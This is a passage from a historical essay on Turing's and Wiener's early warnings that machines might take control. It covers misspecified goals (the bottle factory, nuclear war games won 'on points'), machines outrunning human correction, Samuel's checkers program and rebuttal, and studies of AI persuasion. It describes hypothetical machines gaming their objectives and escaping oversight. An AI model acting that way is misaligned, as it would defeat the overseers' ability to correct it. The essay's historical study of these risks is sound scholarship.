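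Historians disagree about how seriously Turing meant this. Copeland calls the vision of machines outstripping people and taking control "hackneyed" and writes, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." But in the next sentence he says Turing's images reveal a "profound grasp" of what computers might do, at a time when the only computers were tiny and could perform only simple tasks. Copeland finds the prediction lurid but does not say that Turing was joking. Gonçalves, who quotes the criticism but not the praise, reads him as suggesting that the passage is childish comedy.

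The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks Turing was at least partly joking. In *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), she describes his response to public alarm as "gentle mockery" with "a serious edge", and suggests that he almost welcomed a humbling lesson for humanity. Her main evidence is his remark about the pig and the rat, and his fondness for *Erewhon*, which she reads as ridicule of people who opposed machines. Oxford University Press's article goes further. It presents Turing as "a voice of sanity" who satirised both gloomy and rosy predictions, and treats his citation of *Erewhon* as a sign of irony.

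Neither piece of evidence is strong. Both articles quote the remark about the pig and the rat but omit the sentences that follow, in which Turing contrasts that far-off possibility with the much closer danger from machines. He uses the animals as an example of a threat that people can reasonably ignore, unlike the one from machines. He had also made the comparison with other species in his 1948 report, where it reads as a plain argument. Butler said that *Erewhon* mocked the misuse of analogy, not people who feared machines. Turing cites the novel in "A Heretical Theory" but makes the pig remark in the May broadcast, so the citation could not have shown listeners that he was being ironic.

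The Oxford article also reports that Turing called the prospect "remote", but omits his qualification "but not astronomically remote". It adds, correctly, that in 1952 he expected a computer to need at least 100 years to pass his test. He gave that estimate in a BBC discussion with Jefferson, Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, when Newman asked about a match "with no questions barred". The estimate is compatible with expecting a computer to pass eventually.

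People who knew Turing give some support to both sides. His friend Robin Gandy, also a logician, said that Turing intended the 1950 paper as "propaganda" to make people take machine intelligence seriously, and remembered him reading parts aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. Denis Williams, a mathematician at Turing's Cambridge college, recalled that with him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". Hearing his tone of voice in the broadcasts might have helped, but no recording survives, according to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, a site by his biographer Andrew Hodges.

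Gonçalves argues that Turing used humour to make a serious point. On this reading, the 1951 talks satirise intellectuals who defended their own importance, and Turing looked forward to machines humbling them. The sources support much of this. In the 1947 lecture, the 1948 report, the 1950 paper and "A Heretical Theory", the people who resist are intellectuals or expert "masters", and Turing plainly enjoyed their discomfort. The reading also explains why Turing kept working towards machines that he predicted would take control.

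Gonçalves is less convincing when he describes a utopia in which individuals educate their own machines and power spreads more evenly through society. Part of his evidence is a recollection that Turing imagined proud owners repeating the funny things their machines had said that morning, which is weak evidence for a political programme. Turing also expected everyone to lose their position, not just the professors. He wrote in the broadcast that people would feel humbled "as a species", and in "A Heretical Theory" that machines would outstrip "our" powers.

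Others read Turing as giving a sober warning. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *TASRA*, is the best known of them. In the abstract of a talk at Oxford, Russell (2025, *Institute for Ethics in AI Colloquium*) writes that Turing predicted "the eventual loss of human control" and was right to express concern but "wrong to think that doom is inevitable". Turing did make that prediction, and he did express concern, if "anxiety" counts. But "doom" is Russell's word, and Turing never wrote that people would be doomed if machines took control.

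Russell's quotations also make Turing's warning sound starker. The slides for Russell's *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* end the quotation at "take control" and omit the reference to *Erewhon*, Turing's only indication of how this would happen. In *The Control Problem of Super-Intelligent AI*, a podcast interview, Russell attributes the line about outstripping humanity to a radio lecture, then adds what people might manage "if we're lucky", though Turing did not mention luck. Prospect, reporting on a lecture by Russell, combines sentences from the two 1951 talks and attributes them to the 1950 paper.

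Satire and sincere belief are partly compatible here, since Turing could laugh at people for refusing to consider a possibility that he thought was real. He had put the same idea to his employers in a technical report and repeated it to philosophers and radio listeners over three years, as one would expect from someone who believed it. The texts therefore support the claim that he expected machines eventually to surpass people and take control. They count as a "warning" only in a weak sense, because he told people that the prospect might reasonably make them anxious but did not ask them to do anything about it.

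Turing's most explicit statement, "A Heretical Theory", also reached few readers at first. It first appeared in print in 1959, five years after his death, when his mother Sara included it, with some errors, in her biography of him.

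## Wiener on automation, the press and governing machines, 1947 to 1954

Norbert Wiener published his first warning about computers in 1948, three years before Turing's broadcast. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had spent part of the Second World War working on predicting an aircraft's path so that gunners could hit it. After the war he openly refused to do more military work, and most of his scientific colleagues came to see him as an eccentric. Between 1947 and 1954 he warned about factories, newspapers, governments and large organisations. In nearly all of these warnings people do the harm, using machines. The main exception is a 1949 essay, unpublished in his lifetime, in which he wrote that machines might defy human wishes.

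### Feedback

Wiener coined the word "cybernetics" for the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, or using information about the results of one action to correct the next. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) gives the household thermostat as an example. If it is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 16, the thermostat registers the difference and increases the flow of fuel. When the room gets warmer than 20 degrees, it reduces the flow. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes the error.

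Feedback can also make an error worse. Wiener analyses a simple case in which the system responds after a fixed delay. Let *k* be the strength of the correction, so that each error is −*k* times the one before. If *k* is 0.5, an error of 4 degrees in a room's temperature becomes −2, then 1, then −0.5, and keeps shrinking toward zero. If *k* is 1.5, the same error becomes −6, then 9, then −13.5, and keeps growing. The system is stable only if *k* is below 1. Wiener compares a badly designed thermostat to a patient with an injured cerebellum, who reaches for a cigarette, swings his hand past it, and then swings past it again on the way back.

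Whoever controls a system also needs accurate reports from it. A railway signalman cannot assume that pulling the lever moved the signal, since snow may have bent the arm. Each signal therefore has a device that shows him its actual position.

### A society that cannot correct itself

Wiener thought feedback could explain societies because communication holds them together. Each bee in a hive has its own nervous system, but the bees act in unison because they exchange signals. In a society too large for its members to meet, books, newspapers, radio, schools and churches carry the information. Wiener found such societies surprisingly poor at homeostasis, the process by which a living body corrects disturbances and keeps itself stable.

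Wiener believed that small communities are better at correcting people who exploit others. If a man in a village keeps taking advantage of his neighbours, public opinion eventually forces him to leave. In a large society, he argued, powerful people can avoid this correction because wealth protects them from hunger, privacy from public opinion, and libel laws and ownership of the media from criticism. Wiener considered control of the means of communication the most effective of these protections. He described three pressures on the media: profitable outlets drive out less profitable ones, the rich own those that remain, and people who want power are drawn to them. He concluded that "the State is stupider than most of its components".

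Wiener did not expect free markets to solve the problem. He drew on game theory, in which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had analysed how rational players compete. In games with many players, they form coalitions, betray them and form new ones, so the game rarely settles down. Real players are also easier to exploit than the theory assumes. Wiener wrote that a fool's behaviour is about as predictable as "the struggles of a rat in a maze", and that advertisers and politicians use audience ratings and opinion polls to learn what will make him buy a cigarette or vote for a candidate.

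The chapter's case rests on analogy and on Wiener's observation of American life, not on measurements of how well large and small societies correct their mistakes. He was sceptical of friends who hoped that cybernetics would cure society, pointing out that social scientists, unlike astronomers, change what they study. His warning about the press describes people losing the means to notice and correct what is going wrong, which is also part of what Bengio and colleagues mean by passive loss of control. It is not an early warning about AI, however, because it involves no thinking machine.

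### Factories without workers

Wiener's line about a potentiality "for good and for evil", which *The history of digital ethics* quotes, comes from the introduction to *Cybernetics*. A website has reprinted the passage as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*. In the next sentence Wiener turns to automatic factories, where a computer would serve as the nervous system. It would take readings from thermometers and photoelectric cells, drive the motors, and use gauges to check what the motors had done. He thought engineers could build such a factory if they put as much effort into it as they had into radar during the war.

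Wiener compared automation to the first industrial revolution, which had devalued the human arm. No labourer with a pick and shovel could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He expected computers to devalue the human brain in the same way, at least for simple and routine decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators might keep their jobs, but he thought the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

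In the same passage Wiener writes that computers make the dominance of machines, as Butler imagined it, "a most immediate and non-metaphorical problem". He is describing the harm to workers from machines that do exactly what their owners want, not a takeover by the machines. He compares the machines to slaves, and argues that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept a slave's conditions.

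Wiener took his concerns about automation to the trade unions. He first spoke to one or two senior people in the CIO, a federation of American unions, who were sympathetic but could not take the matter further. On 13 August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union (the letter is now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*). A leading industrial corporation had asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic control mechanisms, and he had refused to help, although he knew how he would design the system. He told Reuther that a crisis was bound to come in ten to twenty years, and that a war could bring large-scale unemployment within two years.

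Wiener offered to support either of two policies. The union could help make the machines and secure the profits for labour, or it could try to suppress the idea. The second offer is odd, because he had argued in *Cybernetics* that suppression would only leave the work to the most irresponsible engineers. He also repeated in the letter that other people would soon have the same ideas. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener planned to look for an honest industrial firm, though he admitted he did not know of a suitable one.

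He also took the warning to the general public. In August 1950 the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* reported his forecast of a "decade or more of ruin and despair" (story reproduced on the website Afflictor). His popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950) extends the argument to office workers. In the revised edition of 1954, he still expected unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke", but he added that two large meetings with business managers had made him less pessimistic, because many of them understood the danger.

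The crisis did not come when Wiener expected, and twenty years after his letter to Reuther, American unemployment was lower than when he wrote it. Samuel (1981), commenting on one of Wiener's papers for his collected works, gave a technical reason: like most people in the early 1950s, Wiener had not appreciated how hard it is to connect a computer to the physical world, especially how much factory workers rely on sight. In his view, Wiener had also underestimated what computers would do with information. Wiener did not think he had been wrong. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he called unemployment from automation "no longer conjectural".

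### The governing machine

Wiener's discussion of machines in government begins with chess. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had proposed a way for a computer to play the game and suggested that his proposal might lead to a machine that evaluates military situations and chooses the best move. Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, applied the idea to politics in a review of *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. Wiener quotes the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*.

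Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. It would collect information on subjects such as production and the market, combine this with the average psychology of the population, and calculate what was most likely to happen. It would then work out the best decision for the state. Dubarle treated politics as a game in von Neumann's sense. Since the state would be the best-informed player, it could beat everyone else without violence, by giving each player a choice between "immediate ruin, or planned co-operation".

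Dubarle also explained why nobody would build such a machine soon. It would have to process an enormous amount of information quickly. A deeper problem was that people react to what happens in the game, and their reactions change its rules. His example was the opinion polls that had failed to predict the American election of 1948. He thought predictions could be stable under only two conditions. Either most people would have to be ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit, or they would have to trust a few privileged players to decide for them. The result might be a world state that kept most people happy through deliberate injustice, "a world worse than hell for every clear mind".

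Wiener admired the review but thought the real danger was that some people would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. Political leaders might not even need a machine, if their methods were as narrow and as indifferent to human possibilities as a machine's would be. He did not fear that the machine itself would gain "autonomous control over humanity", because it was far too crude and had less than a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose.

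This answer suggests that Wiener did not, in these years, expect computers to seize power. But he based his reassurance on the limits of the machines of the time. Their great weakness, he wrote, was that they could not "yet" deal with the vast range of possibilities in human affairs, and this had saved people "so far" from being dominated. Better machines would remove that protection, but Dubarle's objection would still apply, because people can react to a prediction however fast the computer that makes it.

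### Social media and AI persuasion

Some readers have found a description of social media in Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, says in his talk *How we need to remake the internet* that Wiener described a computer system that would gather data from people and give them feedback in real time, modifying the behaviour of a whole population through devices they carry. Popova's essay on the book, also titled *The Human Use of Human Beings*, calls Wiener prescient about an era in which algorithms decide what people read.

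Lanier is partly right, because the governing machine collects data about people and predicts their behavior, and its owners use the predictions to steer them. But the idea is Dubarle's, and his machine works on average psychology and large-scale statistics. Neither he nor Wiener, in his reply, describes a system that watches individuals and responds to each one. Dubarle's machine also serves a state, whereas social media companies sell advertising.

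Wiener's account of the press in *Cybernetics* is closer to the business side of social media. In it, people who want money or power measure an audience, learn what it responds to, and supply more of it, but no computer does the measuring. Wiener's recipe for selling an illustrated newspaper is to mix "religion, pornography, and pseudo science" in the right proportions. He described commercial manipulation in this book and discussed a computer that steers populations in the other. Lanier's version combines the two and adds the personal device.

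Researchers can now measure how well a machine persuades people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 AI language models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more so. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

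Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found that tailoring mattered more. They had 900 people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In some debates, GPT-4 had basic facts about the person it was debating, such as age and political affiliation. With those facts, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. It had no clear advantage without them.

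In both experiments, people chose what the machine should argue for. The results therefore bear on the danger Wiener considered more pressing, that some people will use machines to control others, and are not evidence of a machine pursuing its own ends. The experiments also measured the effects of short conversations between one person and one model, which is much less than steering a whole population. Dubarle doubted his machine would work because a population notices what is happening and reacts.

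### Organisations and delegated decisions

Wiener thought that a kind of governing machine already existed. The United States and the Soviet Union were both applying game theory to the Cold War. Each had what Wiener called a "machine-like group of men" following a mechanical technique, rather than one computer that made policy. In the first edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* he had protested against organisations in which orders come down from the top and nothing goes back up, which in cybernetic terms means that they lack feedback.

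Wiener extended the comparison to bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations, which he called machines "of flesh and blood". If an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", he argued, it makes little difference that they are human. In *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Bynum connects this concern with Wiener's principle that justice requires people to be free to develop their full human possibilities. Bynum also finds Wiener's discussions "casual and incomplete" where a reader most wants rigour, and the criticism applies here. If an army counts as a machine, then machines have ruled people for thousands of years, and we learn little from the comparison about what Wiener expected from computers.

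Wiener wrote that before people hand a decision to a computer, they should examine "the laws of its action" and know that it will act on principles they accept. Even then, he held, they remain responsible for the choice. He thought Americans were likely to skip this examination because they had plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", by which he meant knowledge of what their purposes should be. As an example, he described an engineer who bought an expensive player piano but was interested only in the mechanism, not the music.

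*Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, November 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both publicly supported keeping humans in charge. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

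Wiener's test depends on whether people understand the principles behind a machine's decisions, whereas Amodei's distinction depends on how much power they hand over. Wiener's test applies to small decisions as well as large ones. A self-driving car would fail it if nobody had examined how the car chooses between risks. Wiener recognised that the test is much harder to apply to a machine that learns.

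### "The Machine Age" and the question of will

In 1949 Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of *The New York Times*, asked Wiener to write about what "the ultimate machine age" would be like. *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) recounts that Markel disliked the first draft and asked for another. The newspaper then wanted to combine the two and asked Wiener to resend the first. Wiener was in Mexico, did not want to trouble people at MIT to find it, and gave up. Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, found the second draft in the MIT archives in December 2012, and the newspaper printed excerpts in May 2013.

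Most of the essay concerns automatic factories, but near the end Wiener considers how machines might go wrong. He writes that they will do what people ask and "not what we ought to ask". He illustrates this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. A machine could cause this kind of harm without being malicious or even clever. Williamson had made this problem of the misspecified objective the plot of a story two years earlier, and Wiener applies it to real machines.

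Wiener then turns to machines that learn, which revise the programs people gave them in response to their own performance and to outside signals. He warns that any independence people give such a machine is also "a degree of possible defiance". He adds that the genie will not willingly go back into the bottle, and that people have no reason to expect such machines to be "well disposed to us". He concludes that people can be humble and live well with the machines, "or we can be arrogant and die".

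The essay makes two of the six claims, that a wrong goal can cause the harm and that machines may escape correction. Wiener does not say that the machines will be more intelligent than people. His last line mentions death, but it is too brief and rhetorical to count as a forecast of extinction. Because the essay lay in an archive until 2012, it shows only that he had the idea early. The founders of the Singularity Institute could not have learned it from the essay in 2000.

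Much of this was already in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, in a calmer form. In the 1954 edition, Wiener writes that a machine that cannot learn is like the monkey's paw, because it takes its instructions literally. He says a machine that can learn is like the djinnee in the bottle, because it is "in no way" obliged to make decisions that people would have made or would accept.

Wiener uses chess to explain how a learning machine could depart from its purpose because of what it learns, without wanting to rebel. Designers can make a rule a constraint, which the machine can never break, or a preference, which only makes some behaviour more likely. If they fail to make the rules of chess a constraint, a learning machine may turn "without notice" into one that does something else entirely. Bad opponents can also spoil a good machine, he writes, as bad riders spoil a horse.

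Wiener seems to contradict the 1949 essay in "The Future of Automatic Machinery", a paper that Samuel dates to 1952 and quotes in his comments of 1981. Wiener wrote there that the dangers of the machine "are not those of an independent will", and that it merely embodies human "stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. Samuel, who was not a neutral reader, praised the paper as level-headed to contrast it with Wiener's later writings, in which he saw an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation.

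The two statements are partly compatible. A machine can frustrate people's wishes without having a will, as in the chess example. Wiener's 1949 warning also applied only if people built machines that learn, while in 1952 he was judging existing machines. But the tone differs, because in 1949 he wrote about a genie's willingness and good will, and in 1952 he denied that the danger came from anything of the kind. The 1954 edition contains both attitudes. Wiener warns readers about the djinnee, but a few pages earlier he writes that the danger comes from "what man makes of" the machine. He thinks this agrees with Butler's warning, though he tells readers not to take Butler's foresight "too seriously", since nobody in Butler's time understood how automatic machines behave.

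Samuel explains the calmer tone by saying that Wiener believed computers would always be severely limited, because their parts took up so much more space than brain cells. If Samuel is right, Wiener's reassurance depended on the state of engineering and would weaken as machines improved. By 1960, he was writing in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that the catastrophe Butler foresaw was coming nearer.

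## Wiener and Samuel on machines that pursue the wrong purpose, 1959 to 1964

On 27 December 1959, Wiener lectured in Chicago to an American Association for the Advancement of Science committee on science and human welfare. The association's journal, *Science*, printed an adapted version on 6 May 1960 as "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". Wiener argued that a machine could do great harm by pursuing exactly the goal people had given it.

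Williamson built a story around a misspecified objective in 1947, and Wiener raised the same idea in 1949 and 1954 when he compared machines to the monkey's paw. In 1960 Wiener explained why the people in charge might not notice such a mistake and correct it.

Wiener held that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limits, and that this could make them "both effective and dangerous". He rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. People inferred from this belief that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who could step in at any time and change what it did, and so they dismissed Butler's prediction that machines would take control.

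### The checkers program

Wiener's main evidence was a checkers (draughts) program written by Arthur Samuel at IBM. The *AI Magazine* obituary *Arthur Samuel* credits him with the best work of the 1950s and 1960s on making computers learn from experience. It likens games in AI research to fruit flies in genetics, because games make it easy to compare a computer's performance with a person's.

In noughts and crosses, a player can think through every possible continuation and find the best move. Checkers has too many continuations for that, so a program has to estimate. It scores the position that each legal move would produce on several features, such as the number of pieces, their freedom to move and the number of squares they command. Each feature has a weight that determines how much it counts. The program adds up the weighted scores and plays the move with the highest total.

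In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener gives sample weights of 9 for command, 4 for mobility and 4 for pieces, and alternative weights of 10, 3 and 2. Suppose one move gains 2 points of command and nothing else, and another gains 1 point of command, 1 of mobility and 2 of pieces (the points are invented). With the first set of weights, the moves score 18 and 21, so the program plays the second move. With the alternative weights, they score 20 and 17, so it plays the first. Changing the weights therefore changes how the program plays, although nobody has told it to play any particular move.

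A program with fixed weights is easy to exploit, since a trick that beats it once will always beat it. A learning program keeps a record of its games. From time to time it stops playing and calculates which weights would have given high scores to positions from games it won and low scores to positions from games it lost, then resumes play with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, such a program could clearly beat the person who had written it.

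The program's achievement was real but smaller than it sounded, because Samuel was no expert at checkers. Wiener later reported that Samuel could beat it again after some instruction and practice. The program also played endgames poorly because it used the same weights on a nearly empty board as on a full one. It did win a game against a strong player, Robert Nealey, in 1962. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the program a milestone that never lived up to its billing, and adds that its fame gave people the false impression that checkers was a solved game. Wiener shared some of this optimism, but his argument required only a program that had found better play than its author knew how to put into it.

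### The argument

Wiener spread his argument over the whole article, between passages on Nelson's tactics and Bertrand Russell's logic. Put in order, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines that learn can find strategies that their makers did not foresee.
2. They can act faster than people can understand what they are doing.
3. To correct a machine, people need information about what it is doing and time to act on it.
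4. People often describe their purpose to the machine incompletely.
5. So if people cannot interfere once the machine has started, they must make sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want.

The checkers program supports the first premise, within limits. Samuel chose the features, and the program could only change how much each one counted. Wiener admitted that the set of features might be rigid, but held that the program's weighting of them was still original. He went too far when he concluded that such programs "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers, because Samuel could stop or rewrite the program whenever he liked, even though he could not predict its moves.

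On the second premise, Wiener conceded to his opponents that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they can build. But they might need years or even generations to do it, and the machine might finish its task first, so their criticism could come long after it was any use. Turing had predicted that machines would take control because they would outstrip human powers of thought, but Wiener's argument only requires a machine to be faster than people at one job.

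The third premise comes from cybernetics. Wiener treated human control of a machine as a feedback process, which fails if the controller does not know what is happening. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles work normally but the brain receives no signals about their position, so the patient cannot stand up. In the same way, Wiener argued, people may have a working off switch and "not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Turing had mentioned switching off the power as a way to keep machines subservient, but this works only if people realise in time that they need to do it.

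Learning makes this worse, because the programmer no longer writes the strategy. Wiener observed that with automatic programming, designers and operators lose much of their understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions. This makes it hard for them to foresee harm outside the game the machine is playing in time to prevent it.

Wiener supported the fourth premise with a general remark about cooperation. He expected bad results whenever two agencies that are foreign to each other work towards a common purpose but communicate incompletely about what that purpose is. He concluded that if people use a machine whose action is so fast and irrevocable that they cannot intervene in time, they had better make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want and not only a "colorful imitation" of it.

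Wiener's conclusion applies when a machine's instruction is wrong and nobody can step in soon enough. People can therefore reduce the danger either by stating the purpose better or by watching the machine and keeping the ability to interfere. Wiener did not claim that every badly stated goal leads to disaster, or that people must always state their goals perfectly.

### Victory on points

Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would be used to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The checkers program had learned from real games, but such a machine could not learn from real wars, because enough nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. Its makers would have to train it on war games, as armies train their officers. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a policy that won "a nominal victory on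 points" and sacrificed everything else, including national survival.

This example shows how a method that works in checkers can fail outside the game. A checkers player wants to win, and the rules define winning exactly, so the program's target matches the player's purpose. In a war exercise, the score only stands in for purposes such as keeping people alive. A machine that learns to raise the score will serve those purposes only as far as the score tracks them, and the better it learns, the more thoroughly it will exploit any difference between the two.

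The wish in "The Monkey's Paw", which Wiener used again here, follows the same pattern. A human friend would have known without being told that the father did not want his £200 if it meant his son's death. Wiener argued that magic in many tales carries out requests literally, and he expected machines to do the same. In Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", another of these tales, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water but does not know the spell that stops it. Wiener added that even if the spell had been in one of his master's books, the boy might have drowned before he found it. Unlike the operator with a good switch, who lacks information, the apprentice knows that something is wrong but lacks the time to stop it.

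### The bottle factory

Wiener's plainest example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Some invented numbers show how the damage grows. Suppose that the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and sells 6,000, and that the owner looks at the accounts after 180 days. The number of unsold bottles is

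(bottles made per day − bottles sold per day) × days until the review.

The surplus after 180 days is 4,000 × 180, or 720,000 bottles. If the machine ran ten times faster, it would make 100,000 bottles a day, but customers would still buy only 6,000. The surplus would then be 94,000 a day, or 16,920,000 after 180 days. That is 23.5 times the original surplus, because sales did not rise with production.

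If the owner responds by checking ten times as often, every 18 days, he still finds 1,692,000 unsold bottles, more than twice the original surplus. To keep the surplus down to 720,000, he would have to check about every seven and a half days. As machines get faster, people have to supervise them more closely to keep mistakes from growing.

He could also improve the goal. If he tells the factory to make only as many bottles as it sells, the surplus is zero at any speed and with any delay. Even an imperfect goal can limit the surplus. With a cap of 6,500 bottles a day, 90,000 bottles are left over after 180 days, and a faster machine would not add to them. The damage depends on how far the goal differs from what the owner wants, how fast the machine works, and how long he takes to find out.

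Wiener's argument is strongest for actions that are hard to observe and impossible to undo, such as a nuclear attack. It is weak for most of the automation that existed in 1960. No real owner would leave his warehouse alone for six months while bottles piled up in plain sight. The bottles would also do no harm in the meantime, and the owner could stop the machine and sell the surplus slowly.

Wiener's factory also does its damage without resisting its owner, hiding the bottles, protecting its power supply or buying up other factories. Later writers gave those abilities to an imaginary machine that makes paperclips.

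### The clever slave

In a section headed "Man and Slave", Wiener also argued that a master's wishes for his slave conflict. The master wants the slave to be intelligent, so that he is useful, and also obedient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". He imagined a clever Greek philosopher, enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, who must often have controlled his master's actions instead of obeying him. For this reason, Wiener thought better machines were bringing Butler's catastrophe nearer.

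Wiener ran together two different arguments. The bottle factory fails because it follows its owner's instructions, while the enslaved philosopher gets his way by not following his master's. Comparing a machine to the philosopher works only if the machine has wishes of its own, or something that plays the same role. Wiener did not explain where a machine would get them, so his argument about slavery is much weaker than the one about the factory.

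He also saw no specific limit to how intelligent machines could become, and did not think it safe to name the exact level at which the brain is superior. But he expected that "for a long time at least" the brain would remain better at some level, even if that level kept rising. Friends of his expected machines to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, though he declined to make a prediction himself. A program reached that level about 23 years later.

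Wiener therefore argued fully for one of the six claims that make up the modern concern, that a wrong goal can cause harm without malice. He also argued that people may lack the information and time to correct machines. He left open whether machines would surpass people in general intelligence, and he did not discuss machines that improve themselves at a growing rate. He mentioned the end of humanity only in connection with nuclear war.

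Wiener asked people to act. He wanted their understanding of machines to keep pace with the machines' performance. He closed by warning scientists that they cannot always assume that "the faster we rush ahead" to use new powers, the better. He shows little of the joking that makes it hard to tell how serious Butler and Turing were. He clearly believed his argument, since he presented it to a committee on human welfare, published it in a leading scientific journal, and repeated it in lectures at Yale and near Paris in 1962.

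### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960, in a reply excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote. He argued that it has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what people have put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are ones its programmer specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also supplied. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

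Samuel knew more about his program than Wiener did, and he was right that it had no will. This is a good answer to the comparison with the Greek slave, and it corrects Wiener's remark that the program had escaped its maker's control.

Samuel's reply does not answer the argument about purposes, because that argument does not require the machine to have a will. The bottle factory pursues only the goal its owner gave it, and it still ruins him. Samuel's description of machines even fits Wiener's case. A machine with a will of its own might have questioned the order for bottles, but one that can only carry out what people specified in advance will not supply the conditions they forgot to mention.

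The two men also used "put in" differently. Samuel's rules, together with the games the program played, determined its weights, so in one sense he had put everything in. But he could not have known the weights beforehand, as he partly admitted with his phrase about subsidiary intentions. A program that works out intermediate aims from a main goal may arrive at some that its programmer never considered and would reject. If he learns of them too late, it does not help him that they follow from his own instructions.

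Samuel could have pressed Wiener harder by arguing that engineers test machines before relying on them, build in limits, and rarely give a machine they do not understand the power to do anything irrevocable. That would have challenged Wiener's assumption that people would be unable to interfere. Samuel instead denied that the machine had a will, which Wiener's main argument never assumed.

### What *God and Golem, Inc.* adds

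Wiener returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface he dated 30 August 1963, about seven months before his death. Without naming Samuel as a critic, he addressed the objection that a programmer has built all of a machine's apparent intelligence into it. Wiener agreed that this was true in one sense, but said the programmer need not have foreseen all of the machine's new habits. He argued that a programmer who had foreseen them all should have no trouble beating his own program, yet Samuel had lost to his own program rather consistently for a considerable period.

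This is an effective reply to "nothing comes out that was not put in", though a little too quick. A programmer could foresee every rule his machine would follow and still lose to it, because the machine calculates faster and makes no slips. Wiener had better evidence in Samuel's program, which had changed its own weights.

The book also states the main argument more clearly. Magic, Wiener writes, gives people "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", whatever they meant. A machine set to win a war game will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless the program's definition of victory includes survival. Wiener suspected that the United States and the Soviet Union were both toying with the idea of letting learning machines decide when to launch a nuclear attack, though his only basis was that he knew nothing to the contrary. He also pointed out that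 nobody had fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so nobody had the expertise to judge whether the machine's rules for victory were right.

Wiener's *Science* article had described what could go wrong, and his book said more about how to prevent it. He wrote that people usually get what they want by comparing each intermediate result with what they expected, and turning back if it looks wrong. He warned that building this feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. He would not have wanted to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had "a handle by which I could take over control" if he saw it heading for a tree.

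Wiener applied this idea to machine translation. A program that learns to translate needs a standard for a good translation, and he doubted that linguists could write one as a set of formal rules. One possible test was to have one machine translate an English text into Danish, have a second, independent machine translate it back, and see whether an English speaker recognised the result as equivalent. He considered passing this test necessary but not sufficient. He thought it better to have an expert human translator act as critic and teach the machine through exercises, as a teacher instructs pupils. The machine could offer several versions of each sentence for the critic to choose from, so that a person corrected the work throughout, not only at the end. Wiener wanted the same arrangement for medical diagnosis, where he expected a machine working alone to cause "much ill health and many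 deaths" sooner or later.

The proposal anticipates a common way of training AI systems today, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns from their choices. Wiener did not discuss the risk that a machine that learns to satisfy a critic may learn to do things the critic approves of by mistake. Bengio and colleagues describe a case in which human feedback made systems more convincing but no more accurate.

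Wiener was less hopeful about failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. For example, an engineer can design a pump to empty instead of exploding when it breaks down. Wiener considered such devices useful against a danger that people already understand, but nearly worthless against one that nobody has recognised. He gave the example of a danger "remote but terminal" to the human race, which people might discover only when it was upon them. He did not say that machines would cause this danger, so the line is not a forecast of extinction by AI.

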